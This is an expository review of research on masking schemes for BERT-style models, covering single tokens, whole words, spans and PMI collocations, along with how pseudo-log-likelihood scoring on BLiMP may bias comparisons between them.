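SpanBERT scored 88.7 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 5.4 points above the BERT that Google released (83.3), but span masking accounts for only part of that gap. Joshi and colleagues gained 2.6 points by retraining BERT with better settings and another 0.7 by changing how the passages were fed in. The remaining 2.1 points come from span masking and an additional training objective together.

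The change to the input is called single-sequence training. BERT's original training joins two half-length pieces of text and has the model judge whether the second followed the first. Joshi and colleagues dropped this task and used one continuous passage of up to 512 tokens. They suggest that the model benefits from the longer context, or that an unrelated second piece only adds noise.

The additional objective, the span boundary objective, asks for a second prediction of each hidden token. Suppose "Kuala Lumpur" is hidden in "the journals in ■ ■ checks". The ordinary prediction of "Lumpur" uses the model's internal vector at the second blank. The boundary prediction ignores that vector and uses only the vectors at "in" and "checks", plus a code for the position of the blank within the span:

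yᵢ = f(hₛ₋₁, hₑ₊₁, pᵢ₋ₛ₊₁)

loss for token i = − log p(xᵢ | hᵢ) − log p(xᵢ | yᵢ)

The span runs from position s to e, h is the model's vector at a position, p with a subscript is the position code, and f is a small two-layer network. The objective trains the model to store a summary of the span in the tokens beside it.

A second set of experiments, also at 1.2 million steps, added these changes one at a time. The table gives the change in score at each stage.

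| Task | Single tokens, two pieces | Random spans | Single sequence | Boundary objective | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.8 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 86.8 |
| NewsQA | 72.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 74.1 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | +2.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 | 80.3 |
| Coreference | 77.7 | −1.3 | −0.1 | +2.7 | 79.0 |
| MNLI | 86.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 87.6 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 93.9 |
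| GLUE average | 83.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 84.0 |

Span masking accounts for roughly half of the improvement on SQuAD 2.0 and more than half on TriviaQA, but only a quarter of the small improvement on GLUE. The entire gain on coreference comes from the boundary objective. A plausible reason is that the coreference system represents each expression largely by the vectors at its two ends, so it benefits from a model that has learned to store information about a span near its edges. These contributions might have been different if Joshi and colleagues had added the components in another order.

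### PMI-masking and the speed of learning

Levine and colleagues tested whether masking collocations, the word groups on their PMI list, would work better than masking random spans. They wrote all the schemes into one training program rather than rely on other teams' released models, which vary in many details. They then trained the smaller, "base" version of BERT with each scheme on the same 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books, without next-sentence prediction or the span boundary objective.

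They tested the models on SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and RACE. RACE comes from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, and the model picks one of four answers to a question about a long passage. For each task they tried eight combinations of learning rate and batch size, repeated the further training from five random starts, and took the best median. The random starts show how much results vary with the further training but not with the pre-training, because each scheme again seems to have only one pre-trained model.

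The table gives their scores on the development sets, the held-out data that researchers use for tuning.

| Pre-training | Scheme | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps, 16 GB of text | Single tokens | 79.6 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| | Random spans | 80.3 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| | PMI-masking | 81.4 | 70.1 | 84.1 |
| 2.4 million steps, 16 GB | Random spans | 82.7 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
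| | PMI-masking | 83.3 | 72.3 | 84.7 |
| 2.4 million steps, 54 GB | Random spans | 83.2 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| | PMI-masking | 83.9 | 74.8 | 86.0 |

After 1 million steps, PMI-masking beats random spans by 1.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, 1.5 on RACE and 1.1 on GLUE. Random spans beat single tokens by 0.7 points on SQuAD 2.0 but do no better on GLUE. The SpanBERT team, working with models of a different size, also found that random spans improve question answering and hardly affect GLUE. This agreement partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs.

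Levine and colleagues also included a control model trained by hiding the most frequent word sequences as units, whether or not the words belong together. In a simpler evaluation with one fixed setting for the further training, this model scored 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0, close to whole-word masking (79.6) and below PMI-masking (81.3). On RACE it scored 68.8, against 67.8 for whole-word masking and 69.7 for PMI-masking. So besides hiding several words at once, it seems to matter whether the hidden words predict one another. In the main evaluation, PMI-masking scored 81.3 on SQuAD 2.0 with the naive PMI formula and 81.4 with the corrected one. The difference was larger only after longer training on more text, when the test scores were 83.0 and 84.9.

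Levine and colleagues tested the models every 200,000 steps, using the fixed setting. In the 1-million-step runs, the PMI model reached 80.3 on SQuAD 2.0 by step 600,000, above the random-span model's final 80.0. They then trained both for 2.4 million steps, the length Joshi and colleagues used. PMI-masking led by 1.4 points after 200,000 steps, 0.9 after 1 million and only 0.2 at the end, 83.3 to 83.1. The PMI model barely improved after step 1.6 million, when it scored 83.1.

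Levine and colleagues suspected that the PMI model had run out of text to learn from. This is reasonable, since a run of 2.4 million steps with 256 passages each covers up to about 315 billion tokens. If a token takes up about five bytes, the 16 gigabytes of training text hold some 3 billion tokens, so the model went through all of it around 100 times. Levine and colleagues added 38 gigabytes of web text, which reduces the number of passes to about 30, and trained both models again. The PMI model reached 83.3 at the halfway point and 84.3 at the end, while the random-span model finished at 83.2, about the same as with less text.

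These curves suggest that hiding collocations mainly makes learning faster. With a fixed amount of text and enough training steps, a cruder scheme comes close to the same score, as expected if all the schemes are approaching the same target. With more text, the faster scheme has more left to learn, and the gap in scores widens again. It is unknown whether the gap would close again after, say, 10 million steps.

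Results on the test sets, which Levine and colleagues kept for final scoring, are less consistent than those on the development sets. After 2.4 million steps on the smaller collection, PMI-masking still led random spans by 0.8 points on SQuAD 2.0, 1.4 on RACE and 0.6 on GLUE, so random spans hadn't fully caught up. With more text, the lead doubled to 1.6 on SQuAD 2.0 but shrank to 1.0 on RACE. Levine and colleagues write that the extra text increased the advantage on all tasks, but this is true only of the development scores.

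The RACE curves also suggest how noisy these measurements are. On the smaller collection, PMI-masking's lead was 0.2 points at 1 million steps, 1.5 at 1.2 million and 0.2 again at 1.6 million. It is unlikely that the models' real abilities diverged and converged that quickly, so a difference of a point between two single scores may mean little. Differences between implementations are another source of doubt. Levine and colleagues tested the base-sized SpanBERT that Joshi and colleagues had released and got 68.7 on the RACE test set. Their own random-span model, with the same amount of training on the same collection, got 69.5. That gap of 0.8 is more than half the size of PMI-masking's lead over random spans, and it separates two models that hide text in the same way. (SpanBERT also had the boundary objective, which makes its lower score more surprising.)

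The longer runs didn't include single-token masking, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up too. The closest comparison is RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 retraining of BERT, which kept single-token masking but used far more text and computing. Its base version scored 73.0 on the RACE test set, and the best PMI model scored 73.2. RoBERTa trained on 160 gigabytes of text and about 4 billion passages, the PMI model on 54 gigabytes and 614 million passages. The two also differ in other ways, such as batch size, but the result fits the idea that single-token masking can reach similar scores with more training. Masking larger units would still make sense for a laboratory with a limited budget.

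### Practice with spans, or a better grasp of the language?

A better score on a downstream task isn't enough to tell which regularities a model has learned. In SQuAD, the answer is a run of neighbouring words, so a model pre-trained to restore such runs may do better simply because the two tasks are similar, without a better grasp of grammar or meaning.

Zeng and Li (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Masking Length Distribution of MLM*, tested a version of this idea in Chinese. They built two question-answering datasets from a Chinese translation of SQuAD, one with answers of 4 to 6 tokens and one with answers of 7 to 9. They also built two gap-filling datasets from news articles, in which the model has to put nine removed pieces of text back in the right places. The pieces were 7 to 14 tokens long in one dataset and 17 to 29 in the other. They pre-trained four models from scratch, one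 for each dataset, and matched the lengths of the hidden spans to the distribution of answer lengths in that dataset. In the short question-answering dataset, for example, 51.5% of the training answers had 4 tokens, so about half of that model's spans did too.

Each model outperformed the other on the dataset that matched its span length. On short answers, the short-span model had an F1 of 25.03 and the long-span model 24.74. On long answers, the short-span model had 13.09 and the long-span model 13.28. The differences were larger in the gap-filling tests. The short-span model placed 64.6% of the shorter pieces correctly and the long-span model 63.3%. On the longer pieces, the short-span model placed 65.8% correctly and the long-span model 67.0%.

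Zeng and Li conclude that matching the lengths helps a little, but the evidence is thin. The question-answering models were very weak, with an F1 of 25 where students scored 94, and differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points at that level could easily be chance. The scores are averages over three rounds of further training, so the variation in pre-training is again unmeasured. There was also no single-token model for comparison. Still, all four results are in the direction the practice explanation predicts, and the effect of mismatched lengths, at most 1.4 points, gives a rough idea of how much practice might help.

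Other results are harder to explain by practice with spans. RACE is a multiple-choice test in which the model never marks a span, yet PMI-masking beat single-token masking by 2.2 points on its test set after 1 million steps, slightly more than its 1.8-point lead on SQuAD 2.0. QNLI requires only a yes or no answer, and scores on it rose in all of Joshi and colleagues' larger-unit models, though by less than a point. Scores on coreference, which does depend on finding and comparing spans, fell. RACE and SQuAD both require the model to search a passage for relevant information. That would fit the argument that hiding larger units forces a model to use distant context, but neither team tested whether the models used distant context more.

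CoLA is the one GLUE task directly about grammar. The model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and its score is the correlation between its judgements and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, so guessing scores about 0. On the test set, Joshi and colleagues' retrained BERT scored 58.6, the version with single-sequence training 63.5, and the full SpanBERT 64.3. Most of the improvement came with single-sequence training, while span masking and the boundary objective together added 0.8.

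In the PMI experiment, PMI-masking led random spans on CoLA by 2.1 points after 1 million steps and by 5.3 after 2.4 million. With the larger text collection, the lead was only 0.6, because the PMI model's score dropped from 61.8 to 57.4. More text should not make a model worse at recognising grammatical sentences, so the drop more likely comes from CoLA scores varying by several points between training runs. If so, the 5.3-point lead is also weak evidence that masking collocations helps.

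Zeng and Li cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which models pre-trained on text with shuffled word order still did well on many downstream tasks after further training. A masking scheme could therefore improve downstream scores by teaching a model which words tend to occur together, without improving its knowledge of syntax.

### Comparisons on newer models

Pre-training from scratch is expensive, so later researchers have mostly taken an existing model and continued its training with different masks. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiments on the spacing of spans. They started from the smallest version of DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft model, and trained it further on the text of the downstream tasks, with the answers removed. The text came to about 250 million tokens, and the model went through it 20 times. Their scores are averages over 10 runs.

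Continued training with whole-word masking gave results within 0.4 points of single-token masking on nearly every task. Random spans with SpanBERT's length distribution did slightly better, by 0.2 points on SQuAD 2.0, 0.3 on MNLI and 0.4 on RACE. The gain was larger on COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, where random spans scored 73.2 and single tokens 70.9. The scores are averages over 10 runs, which makes the small gains more credible than single scores would, but they are much smaller than those in the earlier experiments. One reason may be that the original DeBERTaV3 had already learned most of what it could from this text, since its SQuAD 2.0 score stayed at 84.8 after further training with single-token masking.

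Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that the distance between masked spans affects GLUE scores. Drawing the distances from a Poisson distribution, which clusters around an average, raised one span-masking model's score by 0.6%. Using a geometric distribution, which favours short distances, lowered another's by 0.6%. Two span-masking schemes can therefore differ by about as much as span masking differs from single-token masking. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they searched for the best settings of the distributions and single-token masking has no such settings.

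*Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* (2025) compares masking units in a different setting. The experiments started with XLM-R, a model pre-trained on 100 languages, and the task was to find translations. For each sentence in one language, a program picks the sentence in another language whose vector is closest. The test used about 300 sentence pairs from each of four Sri Lankan news sources and counted the pairs that the program found in both directions.

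| Masking in continued training | English–Sinhala | English–Tamil | Sinhala–Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original XLM-R) | 93.0 | 80.7 | 86.2 |
| Single tokens | 89.7 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Whole words | 90.3 | 75.4 | 85.1 |
| Random spans | 88.3 | 76.8 | 85.1 |

Masking whole words gave the best result of the three schemes for English and Sinhala, but the worst for English and Tamil. The 0.6-point lead of whole words in the first column amounts to only seven or eight sentence pairs, since one point is about 12 pairs. All three schemes made the model worse than it was before, so the table ranks them by how much they harmed it. Masking larger units is not a safe default when a model has to adapt to new text, at least for languages whose words split into many tokens.

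We have learned less about masking units from models trained from scratch. *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining* (2026) did not test its small Chinese models on downstream tasks, which it lists as its primary limitation. In *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on about 1.2 trillion tokens. They report comparing single-token with whole-word masking over three random seeds and finding that whole-word masking "helps word-level tasks". Three seeds would be an improvement on the older experiments, but the paper gives no scores for the comparison, so readers can't judge how large the benefit was or on which tasks it appeared.

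Their main results show that factors other than the masking unit also affect the scores a lot. They compared their model with RoBERTa-wwm-large, an older Chinese model ("wwm" stands for whole-word masking), on eight tasks from CLUE, the Chinese counterpart of GLUE. The new model scored higher on four tasks and lower on the other four. On C3, a multiple-choice reading test, it scored 82.7 against 73.8, and on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, it scored 52.1 against 74.6. Both models mask whole words, yet the gaps between them are many times larger than any difference between masking units in the controlled experiments.

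Developers of current encoders, which read text in both directions for jobs such as search and classification, have not settled on one unit to mask. Zhao and colleagues followed the design of the English ModernBERT, which they list as using ordinary masked language modelling with 30% of the tokens hidden, but they chose to mask whole words and to change the masking rate during training.

Some recent work still masks single tokens but changes which ones are hidden most often. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, Edman and Fraser (2025) describe an entry to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Every 200 batches, their program checks how often the model has predicted each vocabulary entry correctly. It then hides easy entries less often and difficult ones more often, while keeping the overall masking rate the same. Like PMI-masking, this is meant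 to avoid wasting training on blanks the model can already fill.

This raised the average over seven downstream tasks from 68.5 to 70.0 with a constant 15% masking rate, and from 69.4 to 70.1 with a rate that fell from 40% to 15% during training. These are averages over three runs, and scores on individual tasks moved in both directions. The score on an English pronoun test rose from 64.1 to 66.7 in the constant-rate comparison and fell from 66.7 to 63.5 in the other. Edman and Fraser suggest trying word-level or phrase-level masking next, because hiding groups of tokens together might force a model to learn more about the language. Joshi and colleagues and Levine and colleagues were testing the same hypothesis five years earlier.

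The most thorough recent comparison tests whether a model should begin with left-to-right prediction before it moves on to filling in blanks, rather than which masking scheme works best. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) cites this study, by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, which used 38 models and more than 15,000 rounds of further training. For a model with 610 million parameters, the average score on sentence classification was 87.0 with masked training throughout and 87.9 when the first quarter of training was left-to-right. *MoganBert-TR* repeats the test with two models of its own. On a search task without further training, the model that began with left-to-right prediction put the right passage first 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the purely masked model. The paper does not include a similar test of the masking unit.

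## Do models trained with different schemes learn different grammar?

Downstream scores are a poor guide to grammar, so the most direct evidence comes from the other tests in Samuel and colleagues' 2023 comparison of single-token, whole-word and span masking. The three models showed no real difference on the probes, but the whole-word model scored 3.4 points below the single-token model on BLiMP. Whole-word masking may teach less grammar, or BLiMP's scoring method for masked language models may disadvantage the whole-word model. Most of the evidence favours the scoring explanation, although nobody has yet run the test that would settle it.

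### The experiment

The corpus was the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of late 20th-century British English, 90% writing and 10% transcribed speech. The model has 12 layers, like the base version of BERT, with some later design improvements. Samuel and colleagues built a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens from the corpus, a little over half the size of BERT's. Words average 1.13 tokens each, so whole-word and single-token masking can differ on at most 13% of words in running text.

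Each model processed about 131 billion tokens, or 1,000 passes through the corpus. In those passes, single-token masking hides both pieces of a given occurrence of a two-piece word about 22 times and exactly one piece about 255 times. Whole-word masking hides both pieces about 150 times and never just one, so the whole-word model is never trained to complete the word from one of its pieces.

The table gives the main results, as percentages.

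| Test | Single tokens | Whole words | Spans | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, average of 5 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 73.1 |
| HANS | 64.4 | 63.7 | 65.6 | 49.7 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE, average of 14 tasks | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.1 | not reported |
| BLiMP | 83.4 | 80.1 | 84.2 | 50.0 |

The probe, HANS and GLUE figures are averages over five runs of further training. Each scheme has only one pre-trained model, so the figures don't reflect variation between pre-training runs.

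### Tests on complete sentences

In the first three tests, the model reads sentences with nothing masked. For the probes, Samuel and colleagues combined the vectors from all the model's layers and merged the pieces of each word into one vector. They tested for five kinds of information.

| Probe | Single tokens | Whole words | Spans | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 69.9 |
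| Grammatical relation between two words | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 66.3 |
| Role of a phrase, such as who did what to whom | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 70.9 |
| Type of name | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 85.6 |

The largest gap between schemes is 0.3 points, on the last probe, where the whole-word model leads. In Joshi and colleagues' downstream test of the same ability, whole-word masking scored 1.1 points lower than single-token masking.

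These probes rule out a large loss of grammatical information in any of the three models, but they could miss a modest one. The classifier receives the right words and only has to label them. For grammatical relations, it receives a verb and its subject and has to name the link between them, which is much easier than finding the links in a sentence, as it had to be done in Zhang and Hashimoto's parsing test. A single-token model that trained for only a quarter of the usual time still averaged 95.0.

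HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019, tests whether a model judges that one sentence follows from another by checking whether they share words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The author was paid by the editor" and "The author paid the editor". Guessing scores about 50%. The span model did best, with 65.6%, and the whole-word model worst, with 63.7%, but the standard deviation between rounds of further training was as high as 1.3 points. Doubling the single-token model's training time raised its score by 0.9 points, nearly as much as switching to spans did. HANS scores also depend heavily on the details of the further training. Google's BERT scored 61.8% in Samuel and colleagues' evaluation and 69.0% in another team's.

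The whole-word and span models score about 1.5 points higher than the single-token model on average across GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, but they gain on different tasks. Nearly 60% of the whole-word model's lead comes from CommitmentBank and COPA, which have only 56 and 100 evaluation questions. On the other 12 tasks, its lead averages 0.8 points. About 60% of the span model's lead comes from ReCoRD and MultiRC, which ask for answers to questions about a passage. This matches the earlier finding that span masking mostly helps with question answering.

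On CoLA, the grammar task in GLUE, the single-token model scored 57.2, the whole-word model 58.3 and the span model 58.7, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.9. These results give no sign that whole-word masking harms a model's grammar.

### BLiMP by phenomenon

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the minimal pairs in the *BLiMP* test from templates, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in one word or phrase, or in word order. Individual English speakers chose the intended sentence only 88.6% of the time.

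The 67 sets of pairs fall into 12 groups of unequal size. The last column of the table shows how much each group raises or lowers the whole-word model's overall score relative to the single-token model's. It is the difference between the two models' scores on that group, multiplied by the number of sets in the group and divided by 67.

| Phenomenon (number of sets) | What differs in one example pair | Single tokens | Whole words | Spans | Effect on whole-word total |
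|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument structure (9) | disturbing / boasting | 80.7 | 67.9 | 81.0 | −1.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement (6) | disgust / disgusts | 92.6 | 84.0 | 92.9 | −0.78 |
| Binding (7) | him / himself | 78.3 | 74.6 | 77.3 | −0.39 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (8) | chair / chairs | 96.7 | 93.5 | 97.5 | −0.39 |
| Irregular forms (2) | broke / broken | 91.5 | 86.8 | 94.4 | −0.14 |
| Ellipsis (2) | word order | 88.1 | 85.6 | 91.0 | −0.08 |
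| Negative polarity items (7) | clearly / ever | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.4 | −0.07 |
| Filler-gap (7) | what / that | 83.9 | 83.3 | 85.9 | −0.06 |
| Anaphor agreement (2) | themselves / herself | 94.0 | 92.7 | 94.5 | −0.04 |
| Control and raising (5) | bound / unable | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.0 | +0.02 |
| Quantifiers (4) | fewer than / at most | 68.9 | 70.0 | 74.1 | +0.07 |
| Island effects (8) | word order | 75.0 | 76.7 | 74.3 | +0.21 |

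The whole-word model scores 12.8 points lower on argument structure and 8.7 points lower on subject-verb agreement. These two groups contain only 15 of the 67 sets, but they account for 2.5 of the 3.4 points in the overall gap.

Argument structure concerns which verbs can take which subjects and objects. "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" is acceptable, but "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is not, because "boast" doesn't normally take a person as its object. Warstadt and colleagues note that these judgements can be delicate, since "boast" does take an object in "The spa boasts 10 pools". In a typical agreement pair, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" is acceptable and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is not.

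The two large losses are unlikely to be chance. Samuel and colleagues also trained single-token models for twice, half and a quarter of the usual time, and all four single-token models scored between 80.7 and 82.0 on argument structure. The whole-word model's 67.9 is far outside that range. The 1.7-point gain on island effects is less secure, because the same four models differ from one another by up to 2.9 points on that group. (Island effects are limits on which word a question can ask about. "Which bikes is John fixing?" is fine, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.)

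The span model's overall lead of 0.8 points over the single-token model is also uneven. About 40% of it comes from the four quantifier sets, where the span model scored 5.3 points higher. The four single-token models ranged from 67.1 to 72.6 on those sets, so much of that gain may be due to chance. On argument structure and subject-verb agreement, the span model is within 0.3 points of the single-token model.

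### How a masked model scores a sentence

BLiMP needs a score for each whole sentence. A model that reads left to right provides one naturally, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. A masked language model predicts a token from both sides, and these predictions don't multiply into the probability of the sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore tested a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL. The tester makes one copy of the sentence for every token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the true tokens:

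PLL(s) = Σ log p(sₜ | all the other tokens of s), summed over the positions t

For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" in "The traveler lost the souvenir" into so-uven-ir. If it leaves the other words whole, the sentence has seven tokens and needs seven copies. The probabilities below are invented.

| Copy | True token | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ■ traveler lost the so-uven-ir | The | 0.60 | −0.51 |
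| The ■ lost the so-uven-ir | traveler | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| The traveler ■ the so-uven-ir | lost | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| The traveler lost ■ so-uven-ir | the | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| The traveler lost the ■-uven-ir | so | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| The traveler lost the so-■-ir | uven | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| The traveler lost the so-uven-■ | ir | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | −9.5 |

In BLiMP, the tester computes this total for both sentences of a pair, and the model is correct if the grammatical sentence scores higher. The method works well for models trained with single-token masking. Salazar and colleagues report 84.2% accuracy for the base version of BERT, against 82.6% for a larger GPT-2 model that reads left to right and was trained on more than twice as much text. In one pair, which begins "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill", BERT correctly scored "have" above "has", while GPT-2 scored "has" higher. Salazar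 and colleagues suggest that BERT does better because it also uses the rest of the sentence to predict the verb, whereas the singular name next to the verb leads GPT-2 to the wrong form.

The last three copies in the table contain a partly hidden word. A model trained with single-token masking has had plenty of practice filling such blanks and does so easily, so the total penalty for "souvenir" is only 0.17. A model trained with whole-word masking has never had to fill one. Samuel and colleagues blame its low BLiMP score on this lack of practice but do not rescore the model to check.

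### Is the gap in the model or in the score?

Whole-word training may cause problems here because, during training, a single masked token with visible text on both sides is always a complete word. The model may therefore predict a complete word where the test masks only "ir". If it gave each of the three pieces a probability of only 1%, the total negative log probability of "souvenir" would be 13.8 instead of 0.17. Whichever sentence in the pair contained the split word would be at a large disadvantage, whether or not it was grammatical.

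The effect should be strongest where the tokenizer may split a word in one sentence but leave its counterpart in the other whole. This often happens in argument structure, where nearly every set swaps one content word for another, as in "Some glaciers are vaporizing" and "Some glaciers are scaring". In the agreement pairs, the vocabulary may contain "disgust" but not "disgusts". The groups whose pairs differ mostly in short, common words, such as "what" and "that", change by little more than a point either way. In seven of the eight island sets, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, and so the same pieces, so any penalty for split words should largely cancel. Ellipsis fits this explanation less well, because one of its two sets also only rearranges words, yet the group fell by 2.6 points.

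The span model's results also support this. Samuel and colleagues' spans can begin or end inside a word, so the model was trained on partly hidden words, and it shows no loss on argument structure or agreement. Of the three schemes, only the one that never leaves a word partly hidden has a low score.

Suppose the whole-word model performs at chance on pairs where split words mislead it, and matches the single-token model on the rest. By a rough calculation, this explanation would then account for the observed losses only if split words misled the model on about 42% of the argument-structure pairs and 20% of the agreement pairs. That seems possible with a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, but Samuel and colleagues do not report how many BLiMP words their tokenizer splits.

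One can also argue that the loss is real. To predict the ending in "These casseroles disgust-■", a model has to check whether the subject is singular or plural, because the stem of the verb is visible. This gives the model practice in almost nothing but agreement, which whole-word masking never provides. A model that always has to guess the stem and the ending together may learn less about endings.

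The tests on complete sentences count against this reading, since they involve no blanks. The whole-word model matched the single-token model on grammatical relations and on who did what to whom, which is close to argument structure. It also scored 1.1 points higher on CoLA, where a large proportion of the sentences concern argument structure, according to Warstadt and colleagues. But both results come after further training on labelled examples, which might have fixed a weakness that would show up on BLiMP.

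### Two corrected scores

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) criticised the original PLL for a different reason. It found that, with ordinary BERT models, PLL makes split words look far too probable. "Souvenir" is a fairly surprising word in most sentences, but "so" is easy to guess next to "uven-ir". With the invented figures above, "souvenir" has a negative log-probability of 0.17, while a one-token word such as "wallet" would have one of 3.9 if the model gave it a probability of 2%. The rarer word would score better simply because it has more pieces.

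They compared two corrections that hide more of the word when the model predicts one of its pieces. The left-to-right score hides the piece and all later pieces of the same word. The whole-word score hides the entire word. The totals in the last column are again invented, based on probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.95 for the three pieces under the left-to-right score, and 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 under the whole-word score.

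| Score | Predicting "so" | Predicting "uven" | Predicting "ir" | Total for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PLL | ■-uven-ir | so-■-ir | so-uven-■ | −0.2 |
| Left-to-right | ■-■-■ | so-■-■ | so-uven-■ | −8.6 |
| Whole-word | ■-■-■ | ■-■-■ | ■-■-■ | −18.4 |

The left-to-right score follows the chain rule inside the word:

log p(so | rest) + log p(uven | so, rest) + log p(ir | so, uven, rest) = log p(souvenir | rest)

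Here "rest" is the rest of the sentence. The equation assumes that the missing word has three pieces and that the model's predictions are consistent with one another. For the whole-word score, the model predicts each piece without seeing the others, so the score treats "uven" and "ir" as nearly as uncertain as "so". Kauf and Ivanova conclude that this score penalises split words too heavily.

They tested the three scores on 782 pairs of short, simple sentences, in which BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of the words. A sensible score should be lower for longer sentences and rarer words, and should roughly agree with the scores of a left-to-right model. The original PLL was higher for sentences with more tokens, and it correlated only weakly with word frequency and very weakly with GPT-2's scores. Both corrections did much better, and the left-to-right correction did best overall. The differences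 were smaller in two collections of more ordinary text, where only 8% of the words are split.

The choice of score also affects BLiMP results, although the sentences in each pair are so similar.

| Model | Original PLL | Left-to-right | Whole-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

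A given model's highest and lowest scores differ by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The model was not trained further between measurements, so the whole difference comes from the blanks in the test. That is a substantial part of the 3.4-point gap between Samuel and colleagues' whole-word and single-token models.

When Kauf and Ivanova switched BERT base from the original PLL to the whole-word score, the model lost 3.5 points on argument structure and 3.9 on subject-verb agreement, and gained 1.3 on island effects. Argument structure and agreement, weighted by the number of sets, account for 74% of its overall loss, the same share as in the comparison of the two training schemes. BERT large lost 5.0 and 5.2 points on these two categories, which together make up about half of its overall loss, and gained 1.7 on island effects.

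So a model trained with single-token masking shows a weaker version of the same pattern when the test hides whole words. This is the mismatch in reverse, since BERT's training rarely hid every piece of a split word. The resemblance shows that argument structure and agreement are the parts of BLiMP most sensitive to how the test treats split words, but it doesn't prove that a mismatch caused the whole-word model's losses.

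### What rescoring would decide

The obvious experiment is to score all three of Samuel and colleagues' models on BLiMP with all three methods. It would need no new training.

The left-to-right score, which Kauf and Ivanova recommend, would not be enough. It hides the whole of "souvenir" when the model predicts "so", but then shows "so" when the model predicts "uven", and a whole-word model was never trained on that kind of blank either. Only the whole-word score uses the kind of blank that a whole-word model was trained on. If the whole-word model's BLiMP score rose from 80.1 to about 83 with whole-word scoring, most of the gap would be due to the scoring. If its losses on argument structure and agreement stayed the same, the case for a real difference in grammar would be much stronger.

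A result in between would be harder to interpret, because the whole-word score has a flaw of its own. Suppose the tokenizer keeps "disgust" whole and splits "disgusts" into two pieces. The test then compares the prediction for one blank with the sum of the predictions for two. The number of blanks tells the model how many pieces are missing, but the score ignores how likely that number is. The longer form may lose simply because it is penalized for two predictions instead of one. This flaw, rather than a lack of practice, may explain part of BERT's drop under the whole-word score, so even a whole-word model with good grammar might not reach 83.

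It would therefore help to look separately at the pairs in which the tokenizer leaves every word whole. On those pairs, the three methods give identical scores because each hides one token and shows the rest. Both single-token and whole-word masking train the model to fill in blanks of this kind, so a gap between the models' scores would reflect a difference between the models. If the gap appeared only on pairs with split words, the scoring would be the likely cause, though the whole-word model might still know less about the inner structure of words.

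The tester could also compare the model's predictions for only the words that differ. Warstadt and colleagues tried similar shortcuts on left-to-right models, for the sets that allowed it. The average scores hardly changed, but the scores for some groups did. Transformer-XL did much worse on binding and both kinds of agreement when the score covered the full sentence. Agreement scores can therefore depend on the scoring method even for models trained without masking.

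### The same mismatch between words

A mask can also separate words that belong together. Salazar and colleagues give the example of "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives "San" a log probability of −7.7 and "Francisco", after "San", −0.9, for a total of −8.7. RoBERTa, which was trained with single-token masking, predicts each word with the other one visible and gives them −0.006 and −1.0, for a total of about −1.0. Salazar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a phrase scores higher for being internally consistent and doesn't score lower for being rare. Kauf and Ivanova treat the same property as a fault when the parts belong to a single word. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the score is meant to measure how well the parts fit together or how probable the sentence is.

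A PMI-masked model would not have been trained on "San ■" if "San Francisco" was on its list. Levine and colleagues' test with one hidden token shows the consequences. The table gives the perplexities after 1 million training steps and, for each, the implied average probability (a geometric mean) of the true token.

| Masking in training | Perplexity with one token hidden | Average probability of the true token |
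|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 2.96 | 34% |
| Random spans | 4.30 | 23% |
| Collocations, naive PMI formula | 7.35 | 14% |
| Collocations, corrected PMI formula | 21.85 | 5% |

The PMI-masked model still did best on the downstream tasks. Perplexity predicts those scores poorly, and the clearest example is the two collocation models. They differ only in the list of word sequences masked as units, and their downstream scores are nearly the same, but one has three times the perplexity of the other.

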